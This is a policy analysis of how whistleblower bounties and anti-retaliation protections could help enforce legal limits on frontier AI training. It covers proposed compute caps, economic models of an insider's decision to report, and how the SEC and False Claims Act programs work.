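# Whistleblower rewards and anti-retaliation laws as a means of enforcing limits on AI development

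## Limits on AI development and the laws that reward or protect informants

Whistleblower rewards and anti-retaliation laws are meant to expose hidden violations. A reward pays a person who reports a violation to the authorities. An anti-retaliation law forbids an employer to punish that person and gives them a remedy if the employer does. American authorities have used both for decades against securities fraud and against contractors who cheat the government. Lawmakers have recently extended some protection to people who work on artificial intelligence. Researchers who want governments to limit AI development have proposed using both rewards and protections for the harder task of finding out whether someone is training a model that the law forbids.

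AI development is hard to observe from outside because it happens indoors, on private or rented computers, and its product is a file. An authority may see only a building and an electricity bill, while the people who order the chips, write the code and watch the results know what the computers are being used for. These insiders are employees, contractors or suppliers with non-public knowledge of a project. An insider who learns of wrongdoing through work and reports it to the employer, an authority or the public is a whistleblower.

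### What a training run is and what traces it leaves

A modern AI model consists mostly of parameters, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. The computer passes examples through the model, measures how far the output falls from the target, adjusts every parameter slightly and repeats this a huge number of times. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters. This broad legal definition covers both the first long run on a large amount of data (pre-training) and the later, usually shorter runs that refine the result (post-training), so a developer could not escape a limit by relabelling one as the other.

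The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it uses. One such operation is a FLOP. The total follows from a short multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running time

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 989 trillion operations per second at the precision that Scher and colleagues use as their standard. A thousand H100s running at half that speed for 30 days perform about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. An engineer who knows the number and type of chips and how long a job ran can therefore estimate how many operations it used without seeing the model.

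FLOP is a rough proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, whereas the developer's choices before training determine the operation count. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a level of ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years, so a fixed cap would permit more dangerous models every year.

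Large training runs leave traces. Frontier development needs thousands of specialized chips, which somebody has to buy, house, cool and power. It also needs people with rare skills. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter, though the estimates he draws on range from thousands (technical staff at the leading companies) to tens of millions (every software engineer). Frontier development also produces records, because researchers work better when they write down their ideas and experiments.

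Research toward better models is much harder to detect than a large training run. Scher cites an investigation of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them had required less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. People who witness work on that scale may be the only source of information about it. There may also be fewer witnesses as AI systems replace human researchers. Scher expects these systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect.

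### The rules an informant might help to enforce

A development limit is a legal rule that forbids, caps, delays or sets conditions on the training of AI models or research toward them. Prohibited training is a training run that breaks such a rule. Existing and proposed rules vary widely in severity and in what an informant would have to know to report a breach.

The mildest limits require companies to assess risk and disclose the result. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which passed in 2025, is the leading American example. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes its approach as trusting frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies ways to verify the companies' claims. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and the European Union's AI Act imposes comparable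 duties. None of these laws caps the size of a training run. An insider who reports a breach of them reports that a company's conduct differed from what it published, or that it failed to disclose an incident as required.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed considerably more on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and outlines legislation that would slow development instead. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the terms:

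- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models. The government could block a release, and could also block internal training or use, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. A defined administrative process would govern such decisions.
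- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with "roughly employee-like access".
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement. One way to impose it is a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build its successors.
- A further rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

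For that last rule, Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, an investor's newsletter. A qualified agency would block models that reached a given level of ability without matching safeguards. An informant would find a breach of such a threshold harder to prove than a breach of a compute cap, which can be shown by multiplication, because the proof would depend on test results that few employees see and that experts may interpret differently.

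The waiting period is better suited to informants because it depends on two dates, when training ended and when the model began work on its successor. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure to keep pace with competitors. The 14-day period is voluntary, so an employee who reported only that Anthropic had cut it short would be reporting a broken promise rather than a violation of law.

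At the far end stands an outright ban. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, would have the United States and China lead a coalition of states in halting progress toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people at all cognitive tasks. It sorts training by size:

| Size of run | Rule in the draft agreement |
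|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Above 10^22 and up to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The lower cap on post-training covers any further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect. The coalition's technical body could grant exceptions, such as for medical or self-driving systems. The main cap is strict by current standards. By the proposal's estimates, training the open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so both would have been illegal to train.

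Two features of the draft would make an informant's task easier. Unauthorized development that breaks the training limits automatically counts as an attempt to create superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities, so a supplier or electrician could report a violation without knowing what the chips compute. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a hidden cluster of that size could hardly complete a banned run. But it would pass 10^22 FLOP in a little over a week, so it could carry out runs that require approval.

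As of December 2026, only the duties to assess and disclose are law, and only in some places. Amodei's waiting period and blocking power are proposals that an executive has outlined. The ban is a draft by researchers, who write that the political will for it does not yet exist. No American law, EU law or treaty makes a training run illegal because of its size alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the states have led American regulation so far, and Stanton describes legislation in the United States as largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but any bill would still go to a president who has dismissed calls for regulation. Because laws prohibiting such training have not yet been passed, evidence on whether informants could expose violations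 has to come from other fields.

### Rewards and protection, and how they differ from leaks and audits

A tip is a report of a suspected violation made to an authority. A bounty program is a law that rewards tips, usually with a share of the money that the government then collects. AI researchers most often have in mind the program run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. Scher calls it a direct model. It offers 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. American law also allows qui tam suits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps a share of the money recovered. Both arrangements depend on there being money to share, so under the usual formula an informant would earn nothing for reporting a violation that led to a shutdown order but no fine.

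Anti-retaliation laws try to reduce the harm workers suffer for reporting by letting those who lose a job or promotion over a report claim reinstatement or damages. They cover only protected disclosures, which are reports whose content, recipient and author all meet the statute's conditions. An employee who makes a truthful report to the wrong office, or about a danger that breaks no rule, may have no claim.

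A leak to the press is also whistleblowing in the ordinary sense, and sometimes nothing else gets results. But a newspaper cannot search a data center, stop a training run, or pay the informant a share of a fine, and the law usually protects disclosure to the public less readily than disclosure to an authority. A leak can also spread information that a regulator would keep confidential, such as details of a training method that could help other developers do what a limit forbids.

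Audits have the opposite strengths, since an auditor has a mandate, returns regularly and can demand documents. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes the same for AI companies. But someone must first know where to send the auditor. Scher groups his 28 ways of verifying compliance by target, then sorts each group by priority. He lists auditors under organizations that have declared themselves to the authorities, and ranks whistleblowers first for covert projects, meaning AI development hidden from the authority that enforces a limit. The ranking is his informal judgment of costs and benefits, but the reasoning behind the division is sound, because an insider can reveal a site that no inspector has heard of. The draft agreement therefore has an article on whistleblowers as well as inspections, and Scher would add anonymous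 channels and asylum for informants and their families.

### From observation to deterrence

Suppose a law set a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and an engineer at a data-center company noticed that one customer had kept a thousand H100s busy for a month. Several things would have to happen before anyone could use that observation to enforce the cap.

A whistleblower has to understand what she has seen. Chips in heavy use may be training a new model or running an existing one for paying users, and the two can look alike to someone in the machine room. A developer with something to hide can spread the work over several sites or tell each team only what it needs to know. If nobody knows enough to recognize a violation, no reward will produce a tip.

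She then has to decide to report, risking her job, her career and perhaps her shares in the company. Rewards and protection directly affect this decision, and if they aren't enough, what she knows stays inside the firm.

A willing informant still needs a reporting office that she can find, that will keep her name secret, and that has authority over the matter. Without one, she may stay silent, complain to a manager who is part of the problem, or send the tip to an agency that has no power to act on it.

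Next, someone has to check the tip, which takes staff who can read a training log and the legal power to enter sites, copy files and question people before the records disappear. Even a strong inspection power may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so. If tips go unchecked, violators can carry on and those falsely accused remain under suspicion.

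Once a violation is confirmed, the violator must face a penalty. In a bounty program the fine also funds the reward, so a small fine weakens the incentive to report. Timing matters more for AI than for fraud. A court can order a company to repay stolen money years later, but a finished model is a file that people can copy, so a penalty imposed after training may punish the developer without undoing the harm. The draft agreement requires a government that discovers an illegal run to report it and halt it, which helps only if the tip comes while the run is still going.

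The last step is deterrence, in which other developers do not break the limits because they have seen a violator sanctioned or expect that violators will be. If each of the five earlier steps had a 70 percent chance of succeeding once the previous one had, a hypothetical figure, a violation would lead to a sanction with a probability of 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. A company that weighed only expected profit would then comply only if the sanction were about six times what it stood to gain from the violation. Making one step certain to succeed would raise the probability only to 24 percent, and if any step always failed, the probability would be zero, however large the reward. The steps also affect one another, because an engineer who expects the agency to ignore her has little reason to write to it.

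Deterrence need not depend only on informants, since many people and companies obey a prohibition because it is the law, and investors avoid illegal ventures. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative and sensitive to how credible enforcement is. A fall of that size would be a great success in most fields of law, but AI limits may have to meet a higher standard. Amodei, in arguing against self-regulation, says that even if most frontier companies operate safely, one that does not is enough to put the public at risk.

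## The insider's choice: when reporting is worth the cost

An engineer who recognizes a prohibited training run still has to decide whether to tell anyone. Economists model this kind of decision by putting a money value on everything she stands to gain or lose, including things that nobody buys or sells, such as a clear conscience. In a simple version, she reports if

p·R + m > r·(1 − k)·L + s

The left side holds her gains and the right side her losses:

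- p is the chance that her tip leads to a sanction that the violator actually pays, and so to a reward.
- R is the reward.
- m is the moral value of reporting, meaning the sum she would give up to have done the right thing.
- r is the chance that her employer retaliates.
- L is what retaliation would cost her in career earnings and equity (her shares and options in the company).
- k is the share of that loss which the law restores, from 0 (no protection) to 1 (full compensation).
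- s is the social cost, such as lost friends and standing, which she bears whether or not the employer retaliates.

Solving for R gives the smallest reward that would move her:

R > [r·(1 − k)·L + s − m] / p

Suppose L is $4 million, r is 0.6, s is $0.5 million, m is $1 million and p is 0.1. Only r has any empirical basis. It is close to the retaliation rate that Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found among well-known whistleblowers. Without legal protection, her expected loss from retaliation is 0.6 × $4 million, or $2.4 million. Adding the social cost brings the total to $2.9 million, and her conscience offsets $1 million of that. The reward has to make up the remaining $1.9 million, and because she has only a one in ten chance of collecting it, it must exceed $19 million. If the law restores half of her loss from retaliation (k =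 0.5), the shortfall drops to $0.7 million and the reward need only exceed $7 million.

So protection and rewards can partly replace each other, at a rate that depends on p. In this case, reducing her expected loss by one dollar has the same effect on her decision as raising the reward by ten dollars. If the law restored 80 percent of the loss, she would report without any reward.

Protection can only cancel a loss, however, so the insider still needs a reason to report. If m were zero, even perfect protection would leave her $0.5 million short because of the social cost, and she would need a reward above $5 million. Bigus and Momsen (2023), in *Whistleblowing*, a review of the legal and economic research, make the same general point that protection has to be combined with a reward or with a motive the insider already has. The size of the sanction limits the reward. At the SEC's top rate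 of 30 percent, a $19 million reward requires a sanction of more than $63 million.

The third option is to raise p. If better investigators doubled it to 0.2, the reward needed without protection would halve to $9.5 million. At least 12 of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied doubted that anyone would act on their report.

All these figures are probably too low for a real person. The inequality values a one-in-ten chance of $19 million at $1.9 million, but few people with a mortgage would give up a salary for that chance, especially when the salary stops immediately and the reward may come years later.

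### The developer's side and the size of the reward

A developer that cares only about money complies if

q·F > G

where q is the chance that the authority detects the violation and imposes a sanction, F is the size of the sanction, and G is the gain from violating. Suppose an illegal model would earn its developer $500 million. A $1 billion sanction deters if q is above 50 percent. A $600 million sanction needs q above 83 percent, and a sanction under $500 million deters at no value of q. Rewards enter this condition only through q. Insiders differ in their consciences, savings and prospects, so a larger reward tips the inequality for more of them and makes a report more likely.

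Givati (2017), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, works out the lowest reward that will deter violations. It rises with the ratio of the violator's gain to the sanction, and with how much the informant stands to lose by reporting. It also rises with the chance that a true report fails, because an informant who may get nothing needs a larger reward. Minor violations may call for larger rewards than grave ones, because the law usually punishes them more lightly and the authority has to catch a greater share of them to deter the rest. A young employee of a start-up may also need a larger reward than a car worker close to retirement, who has less of a career to lose.

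The usual American formula pays a share of the sanction, so a light sanction produces a small reward in the cases where Givati's argument calls for a large one. Thirty percent of a $20 million fine is $6 million, which would not persuade the engineer in the example to report, even with half her loss restored. Givati notes that the rules the SEC and the IRS use to set individual awards include none of his factors.

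His earlier paper, *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016), addresses the broader question of which reward is best for society as a whole. In its model, an employer chooses whether to break the law, an employee chooses whether to report, and a false report has some chance of succeeding. The more reporting hurts the employee, the higher the best reward, up to a point. Beyond that point the best reward is zero, because society does better to tolerate the violation than to put the informant through exposing it. The model also favors rewards over police work as long as the risk of false reports is small, because investigations use up resources, whereas a reward only moves money from one person to another.

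Beri and Baker apply the rising part of this result to AI. The gain from an illegal lead in AI could be enormous, insiders may be giving up some of the best-paid careers in the world, and the field is small enough for news of a report to spread. They conclude that an AI program may need to pay more than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent. They don't discuss the drop to zero, which matters for the milder development limits. How soon the drop comes depends on how the harm to the informant compares with the harm from the violation. If the violation is a training run that could endanger the public, reporting is almost always the better outcome, however much the informant loses. If it is a late safety disclosure, the informant's ruined career may well be the greater harm, and strong protection with no reward could be the right policy.

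### Why motives matter

So far m has been a fixed number. Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, ask what happens when it comes from different motives. They leave out rewards and consider how readily a government acts on tips and how heavily it punishes. Drawing on psychology and sociology, they suppose that some people report to ease their conscience, some to make society better off, and some to harm their employer. The best policy depends on the motive, but in general it does not set the highest possible penalty or pursue every complaint, even if pursuit costs nothing.

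This is less surprising if m can vary in the inequality. For someone easing her conscience, m comes from the act of telling and hardly depends on what the authority does. For someone who wants to stop the harm, m counts only if the tip works. If the engineer in the example had a one-in-ten chance of stopping the run, her $1 million of moral value would fall to $0.1 million, and the reward she needs without protection would rise from $19 million to $28 million. For someone with a grudge, m grows with the penalty, so heavier fines attract more tips from people who want to hurt the company, including tips about trivial breaches.

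Whistleblowers seem to have mixed motives. Beri and Baker found signs of a moral motive in at least 26 of their 30 cases, a grudge in at least 10 and a financial motive in 8. Their sample probably understates the influence of money, because it consists of famous cases in which the whistleblower was heard, and only four of the 30 used a procedure that could have paid them. A much larger survey also suggests that conscience matters. Dungan, Young and Waytz analyzed answers from more than 42,000 US government employees and found that moral concerns predicted who reports better than fear of reprisal did, according to Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*.

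Rewards may also change m. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, raise the possibility that the public sees a paid whistleblower as a greedy snitch rather than a hero, and that insiders who expect this have less reason to report. If the offer of money cut the engineer's m from $1 million to $0.4 million, she would need a reward of $25 million rather than $19 million, and any reward under $6 million would make her less willing to report than no reward at all. Experiments can test whether this happens in practice.

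### False reports

Rewarding true reports also tempts people to invent false ones. False reports lead to wasted investigations, and if they succeed often enough, a company that obeys the law may be fined anyway, so it has less to lose by breaking the law.

Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, model the problem with a court that makes two kinds of error. It acquits a guilty company with probability a and convicts an innocent one with probability b. An employee whose report succeeds receives R. One whose report fails pays a penalty f for a false accusation, even if the report was true. Retaliation costs the employee P either way. With no moral motive in the model, the employee reports a guilty company if

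(1 − a)·R > a·f + P

and an innocent one if

b·R > (1 − b)·f + P

A good program satisfies the first condition and not the second, which leaves a window of acceptable rewards. The width of the window depends on the court. The table takes the $2.9 million cost of reporting from the unprotected example as P, sets f at $1 million and gives both errors the same probability. (The rewards are smaller than before because every report in this model goes to trial.)

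| Chance of each error | Reward must exceed | Reward must not exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.3 million | $38 million |
| 25% | $4.2 million | $14.6 million |
| 40% | $5.5 million | $8.75 million |

Almost any sensible reward will lead employees to report only guilty companies if courts are accurate, but if courts often err, a legislature would need luck to choose a reward that does so. A reward that is too high leads employees to report regardless of guilt, which weakens deterrence. If courts then convict 40 percent of innocent companies and acquit 40 percent of guilty ones, the expected penalty for breaking the law, beyond what an innocent company already faces, falls from 60 percent of the fine to 20 percent.

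Stronger protection also shifts the window. Halving the loss from retaliation reduces P to $1.7 million, and at 40 percent error the window becomes $3.5 million to $5.75 million. A $6 million reward that was safe before would now attract fabricated reports. A legislature that strengthens protection may therefore have to lower the reward or raise the penalty for lying. Buccirossi and colleagues favour criminal penalties for fabrication, since a fine can take no more than the liar owns. In their model, only greater accuracy helps in every respect.

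The risk from false tips about AI depends on the rule. An inspector can count chips, so a false tip about an undeclared cluster should be quick to disprove. A forged test result showing that a model has crossed a capability threshold would be harder to refute. Most failed tips are probably not forgeries. Bigus and Momsen cite a count in which 237 of 770 outside reports of financial misconduct at listed American companies were substantiated, but a report can fail because the evidence was thin or the informant misread it. Beri and Baker point out that compliance depends less on the number of false tips than on the share that succeed.

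### Collusion and silence money

An informant and a violator can also work together. Beri and Baker point out that if the reward were larger than the sanction, a company could break the law, have a friendly employee report it, pay the fine and split the surplus with the employee. They conclude that the reward must stay below the sanction.

That ceiling may not be low enough for AI. A company whose accomplice collects the reward pays only F − R on balance. With a $1 billion fine, a 30 percent reward and an illegal gain of $800 million, certain detection would deter a company that had to pay the full fine, but a colluding company loses only $700 million and comes out ahead. To prevent this, the fine minus the reward has to exceed the gain, or the law has to deny rewards to people who planned the violation, as the American False Claims Act does.

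The opposite kind of collusion, a payment for silence, is a reason for larger rewards. Buccirossi and colleagues consider an employee who can ask management for a bribe before reporting. If conviction were certain, a company facing a $100 million fine would pay up to that amount to avoid it. An employee who could earn $30 million by reporting would accept anything above that, so both would gain from a deal at, say, $50 million. Unless such deals are costly to arrange, only a reward larger than the fine prevents them.

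No reward can be both smaller and larger than the fine, so the amount alone cannot solve both problems. Keeping the reward below the fine seems more important, because hush money has other weaknesses. The company has to pay everyone who knows, and each of them can demand more later. Legislatures can also make the payment a crime.

A company can also pay for silence through bonuses and equity rather than an obvious bribe. Bigus and Momsen describe a model by Friebel and Guriev in which a manager who can prove that an executive has manipulated earnings gets a higher bonus for keeping quiet. They also cite evidence from company records that whistleblowing to outsiders is rarer where ordinary employees hold more unvested stock options, which they usually forfeit if they leave early. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity. Even if nobody retaliates, owning shares discourages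 reporting, because a successful tip may sharply reduce their value. An insider with $2 million in shares that a sanction would make worthless needs roughly $2 million more in reward to offset the loss, which no anti-retaliation law restores.

Buccirossi and colleagues oppose requiring insiders to complain internally before going to an authority, since this gives guilty managers advance notice and a chance to offer silence money. But an internal report can also stop a violation before it happens. Iwasaki (2025) finds that as outside rewards grow, the probability of internal reporting first rises and then falls to zero, so the best reward balances prevention inside the company against deterrence from outside. Ronghuo Zheng's research, which the McCombs School of Business describes in *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, likewise suggests that oversized payouts can discourage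 internal communication and delay repairs. Which argument is stronger depends largely on who is guilty. An internal report is the quickest remedy if a team has exceeded its approved training budget without telling the chief executive, but it warns the violator if the chief executive ordered the run.

### Believers, accomplices and people who wait

The inequality works best for an innocent bystander who disapproves of what she sees, but many people on a prohibited project would not fit that description.

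Some insiders would believe in the project, perhaps because they think the model will cure diseases or that a rival will build it if they don't. For them, m is negative. If the engineer in the example felt that reporting would be a $5 million wrong, she would need a reward above $79 million without protection and above $55 million with full protection, so neither tool is likely to persuade her. Employers can also hire more people like her. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot and Mungan, 2024) examines what follows if companies prefer applicants who seem unlikely to report. De Mot and Mungan acknowledge that direct evidence of the practice is hard to find, because managers have good reason to hide it. A covert project would have an even stronger reason to choose its staff this way, but it would have less control over the beliefs of the people who deliver its chips or maintain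 its cooling.

Other insiders would be accomplices. Beri and Baker judged that between 20 and 33 percent of their whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing, and on an illegal training run nearly every knowing participant might be liable. Let J be the punishment an accomplice faces. Reporting adds an expected punishment of j·J, where j is the chance of punishment after confessing, but removes one of c·J, where c is the chance of punishment after staying silent. With J at $2 million, j at 0.5 and c at 0.2, the reward the engineer would need without protection rises from $19 million to $25 million. Immunity for informants sets j to zero and lowers the required reward to $15 million, less than an innocent colleague would need. Depoorter and De Mot (2004), in *Whistle Blowing*, observe that the best witnesses to secret frauds are often implicated in them, so authorities often have to promise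 both immunity and rewards.

Offering immunity makes people more willing to join an illegal project, since they know they can escape punishment by reporting it. One remedy is to offer immunity only to the first person who comes forward. Buccirossi and colleagues summarize a 2004 model by Spagnolo in which the first accomplice to report receives a reward funded by the fines on the others. Each member then fears that another will report first, and this distrust can prevent the violation even if the authority never inspects anyone. The model assumes that the members want profit, however, and people who share a conviction about their work may trust each other more than the members of a price-fixing cartel do.

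The third group disapproves but waits for someone else to report. Ethical Systems' *Why Do People Become Whistleblowers?* describes research in which people first judge how serious the wrongdoing is and then ask whether reporting it is their job or someone else's. An insider who mainly wants the run stopped has good reason to hope that a colleague will report it instead. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of that, her own report adds only half as much moral value, and the reward she needs rises from $19 million to $24 million. Her colleagues may be reasoning the same way, so a project with many witnesses is less likely to be reported than their number would suggest.

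The prospect of a larger reward can also delay a report. Bigus and Momsen report an argument by Depoorter and De Mot that a reward proportional to the damage gives an informant a reason to let the fraud grow, particularly if no other insider is in a position to report it. Suppose an insider's expected reward grows by 10 percent for each week that an illegal training run continues, and the chance that a colleague claims it first is 5 percent a week. Waiting a week multiplies her expected reward by 1.10 × 0.95, or 1.045, so she waits. If the colleague's chance is 15 percent, the product is about 0.94 and she reports at once. Such a delay could last until the model is finished.

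## How American bounty programs turn a tip into a payment

An insider who delays reporting in the hope of a larger reward may receive a smaller one. In the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2025, the SEC reduced eight rewards because the informant had waited too long, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Under the SEC's program, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, an informant gives the agency what she knows and the agency brings the case. Under the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law that deals with fraud against the federal government, the informant files a lawsuit herself.

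### From tip to award at the SEC

Any individual can send the SEC a tip, including a foreigner or a trader who has never worked for the company being reported. The rules exclude from rewards most people whose job is to find or handle wrongdoing, such as directors, compliance staff and auditors, though some can qualify after waiting 120 days. Lawyers generally can't claim a reward for what a client told them in confidence.

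The tip must be voluntary, so the informant has to submit it before the SEC or certain other authorities ask her about the matter. It must contain original information, meaning facts she knows herself or her own analysis, that the SEC did not already have. It must also lead to a successful case, by starting an investigation or adding significantly to one. A claim fails if the tip never reached the enforcement staff or if they did not use it.

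To qualify for a reward, a whistleblower has to report to the SEC itself, not only to her employer or a journalist. If an employee complains inside the company first and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her tip as if it had arrived on the date of her internal complaint.

An informant who wants to stay anonymous must hire a lawyer, who checks her identity, keeps her signed form and submits the tip to the SEC without her name. She must identify herself to the SEC before it pays her, but it does not publish her name.

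The case must then produce more than $1 million in monetary sanctions. The SEC posts a notice of each case that does, and informants have 90 days to apply for a reward. Staff make a preliminary decision, the applicant has 60 days to contest it, and the commissioners issue the final order. An applicant can appeal a refusal in court, but not a percentage within the legal range. In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted rewards to 48 people and refused 275, so about one applicant in seven succeeded.

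All the informants in a case share a single reward of 10 to 30 percent. The percentage rises with the importance of the information and with the informant's later help, such as explaining complex transactions or pointing staff to witnesses. It can also rise if she used the company's internal reporting system, or if the violation was ongoing or took place abroad, where the SEC could hardly have detected it alone. It falls if she delayed reporting, interfered with the company's internal reporting or took part in the misconduct. In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced four rewards because the informants had taken part in the misconduct.

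Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that an informant gets the full 30 percent if none of those negative factors applies and the reward would not exceed $5 million, which covers collections of up to about $16.7 million. The presumption is a small step toward the larger rewards that Givati concludes lightly punished violations may need, but 30 percent of a $2 million sanction is still only $600,000.

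The SEC has no deadline at any of these stages, and several years can pass between tip and payment. The SEC says that a fraud investigation alone may take two years or more (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). Payment also lags behind the award. The SEC paid informants $170 million in fiscal 2025 but granted only about $60 million in new rewards, so more than $100 million of the payments were for earlier awards. For an insider who discounts future money at 8 percent a year, a $6 million reward that arrives after five years is worth about $4.1 million on the day she reports.

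### The False Claims Act: the informant sues

Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money owes the government three times its loss, plus a penalty for each violation. Either the attorney general or an informant can sue to recover this money. An informant's suit is called a qui tam suit.

The informant files her complaint under seal, so the court keeps it secret and only the government receives a copy. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and a judge can extend it for good cause. During that time the Justice Department investigates while the defendant, in principle, doesn't know about the suit. The department then decides whether to join the case. If it joins, it takes charge and the informant receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds. If it declines, she can continue alone at her own expense and risk, and she receives 25 to 30 percent if she wins.

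Suppose a contractor has overcharged the government by $10 million. Triple damages come to $30 million before penalties. The informant would receive between $4.5 million and $7.5 million if the government joined the case, and between $7.5 million and $9 million if she won without it. Because the law triples the damages, she can earn 45 to 90 percent of the original loss while the government still recovers more than it lost. A court can reduce her share if she planned the fraud, and she receives nothing if she is convicted of a crime for her part in it.

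The government can decline to join a qui tam suit and later step in to end it. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She reported breaches of the trial's rules to her supervisors and then to the Food and Drug Administration, and Ventavia fired her the day she contacted the agency. She sued in January 2021. The government at first declined to join, but later intervened to end the suit, arguing that it lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies. In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C* (Willett, 2026). Courts give the government wide latitude in such decisions, so an informant whose evidence embarrasses a favored program may lose her case without a trial. An administration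 that supported an AI project could use the same power to end a suit against it.

### What the programs collect and pay

The SEC's figures for fiscal 2025 look very different from those for 2024. The 2024 figures come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and from three law firms' accounts: Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Announces 2025 Enforcement Results*, Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out* and Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results*.

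| SEC program | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tips received | about 24,980 | about 27,000 |
| Tips, leaving out two very prolific senders | about 11,000 | about 15,000 |
| Money ordered in all SEC cases | $8.2 billion | $17.9 billion |
| Rewards granted | over $255 million | over $60 million |
| People rewarded | 47 | 48 |

Two people sent about 12,000 of the tips in 2025 and more than 14,000 in 2024. Excluding theirs, the number of tips rose by roughly a third, compared with 8 percent overall.

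The average SEC reward fell from about $5.4 million to $1.25 million. Part of the drop comes from a single award of about $98 million that two people shared in 2024, but the other 45 recipients that year averaged around $3.5 million. An average reward in either year would not have persuaded the engineer in the earlier example to report, even with half of her loss restored.

The engineer's chances of a reward might be worse than the one in ten assumed in the example. Forty-eight informants were rewarded in 2025, against 15,000 tips, or about three in a thousand. That ratio is crude because those informants had sent their tips years earlier, and an insider with documents surely does better than the average sender, but there is no better published figure for an engineer deciding whether to risk her career.

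False Claims Act cases involve far more money. Settlements and judgments exceeded $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025, the highest in the law's history, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. More than $5.3 billion of that came from qui tam suits. Informants filed 1,297 new ones, up from the previous record of 980 a year earlier. Health care accounted for over $5.7 billion of the total. Chou, McElroy and McGuinness (2026) put the informants' rewards at over $330 million. The department's announcement doesn't include the number of people who shared that money.

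That $330 million is only about 6 percent of $5.3 billion, although the usual minimum share is 15 percent. Much of the gap is probably money that the government has been awarded but has not collected. The record total includes large judgments under appeal, among them $1.6 billion against the drug maker Janssen, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

### Fewer SEC cases since 2025

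The SEC's record total for 2025 is even less representative. Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026) attributes $14.9 billion of the $17.9 billion to one judgment over Robert Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme, a case the SEC first brought in 2009. Insurance Journal's *SEC Enforcement Activity Drops Dramatically as Agency ‘Resets’* (2026) puts the total without that judgment at $2.7 billion. The number of enforcement actions fell by 22 percent to 456, and the SEC filed nearly half of those before the change of administration in January 2025.

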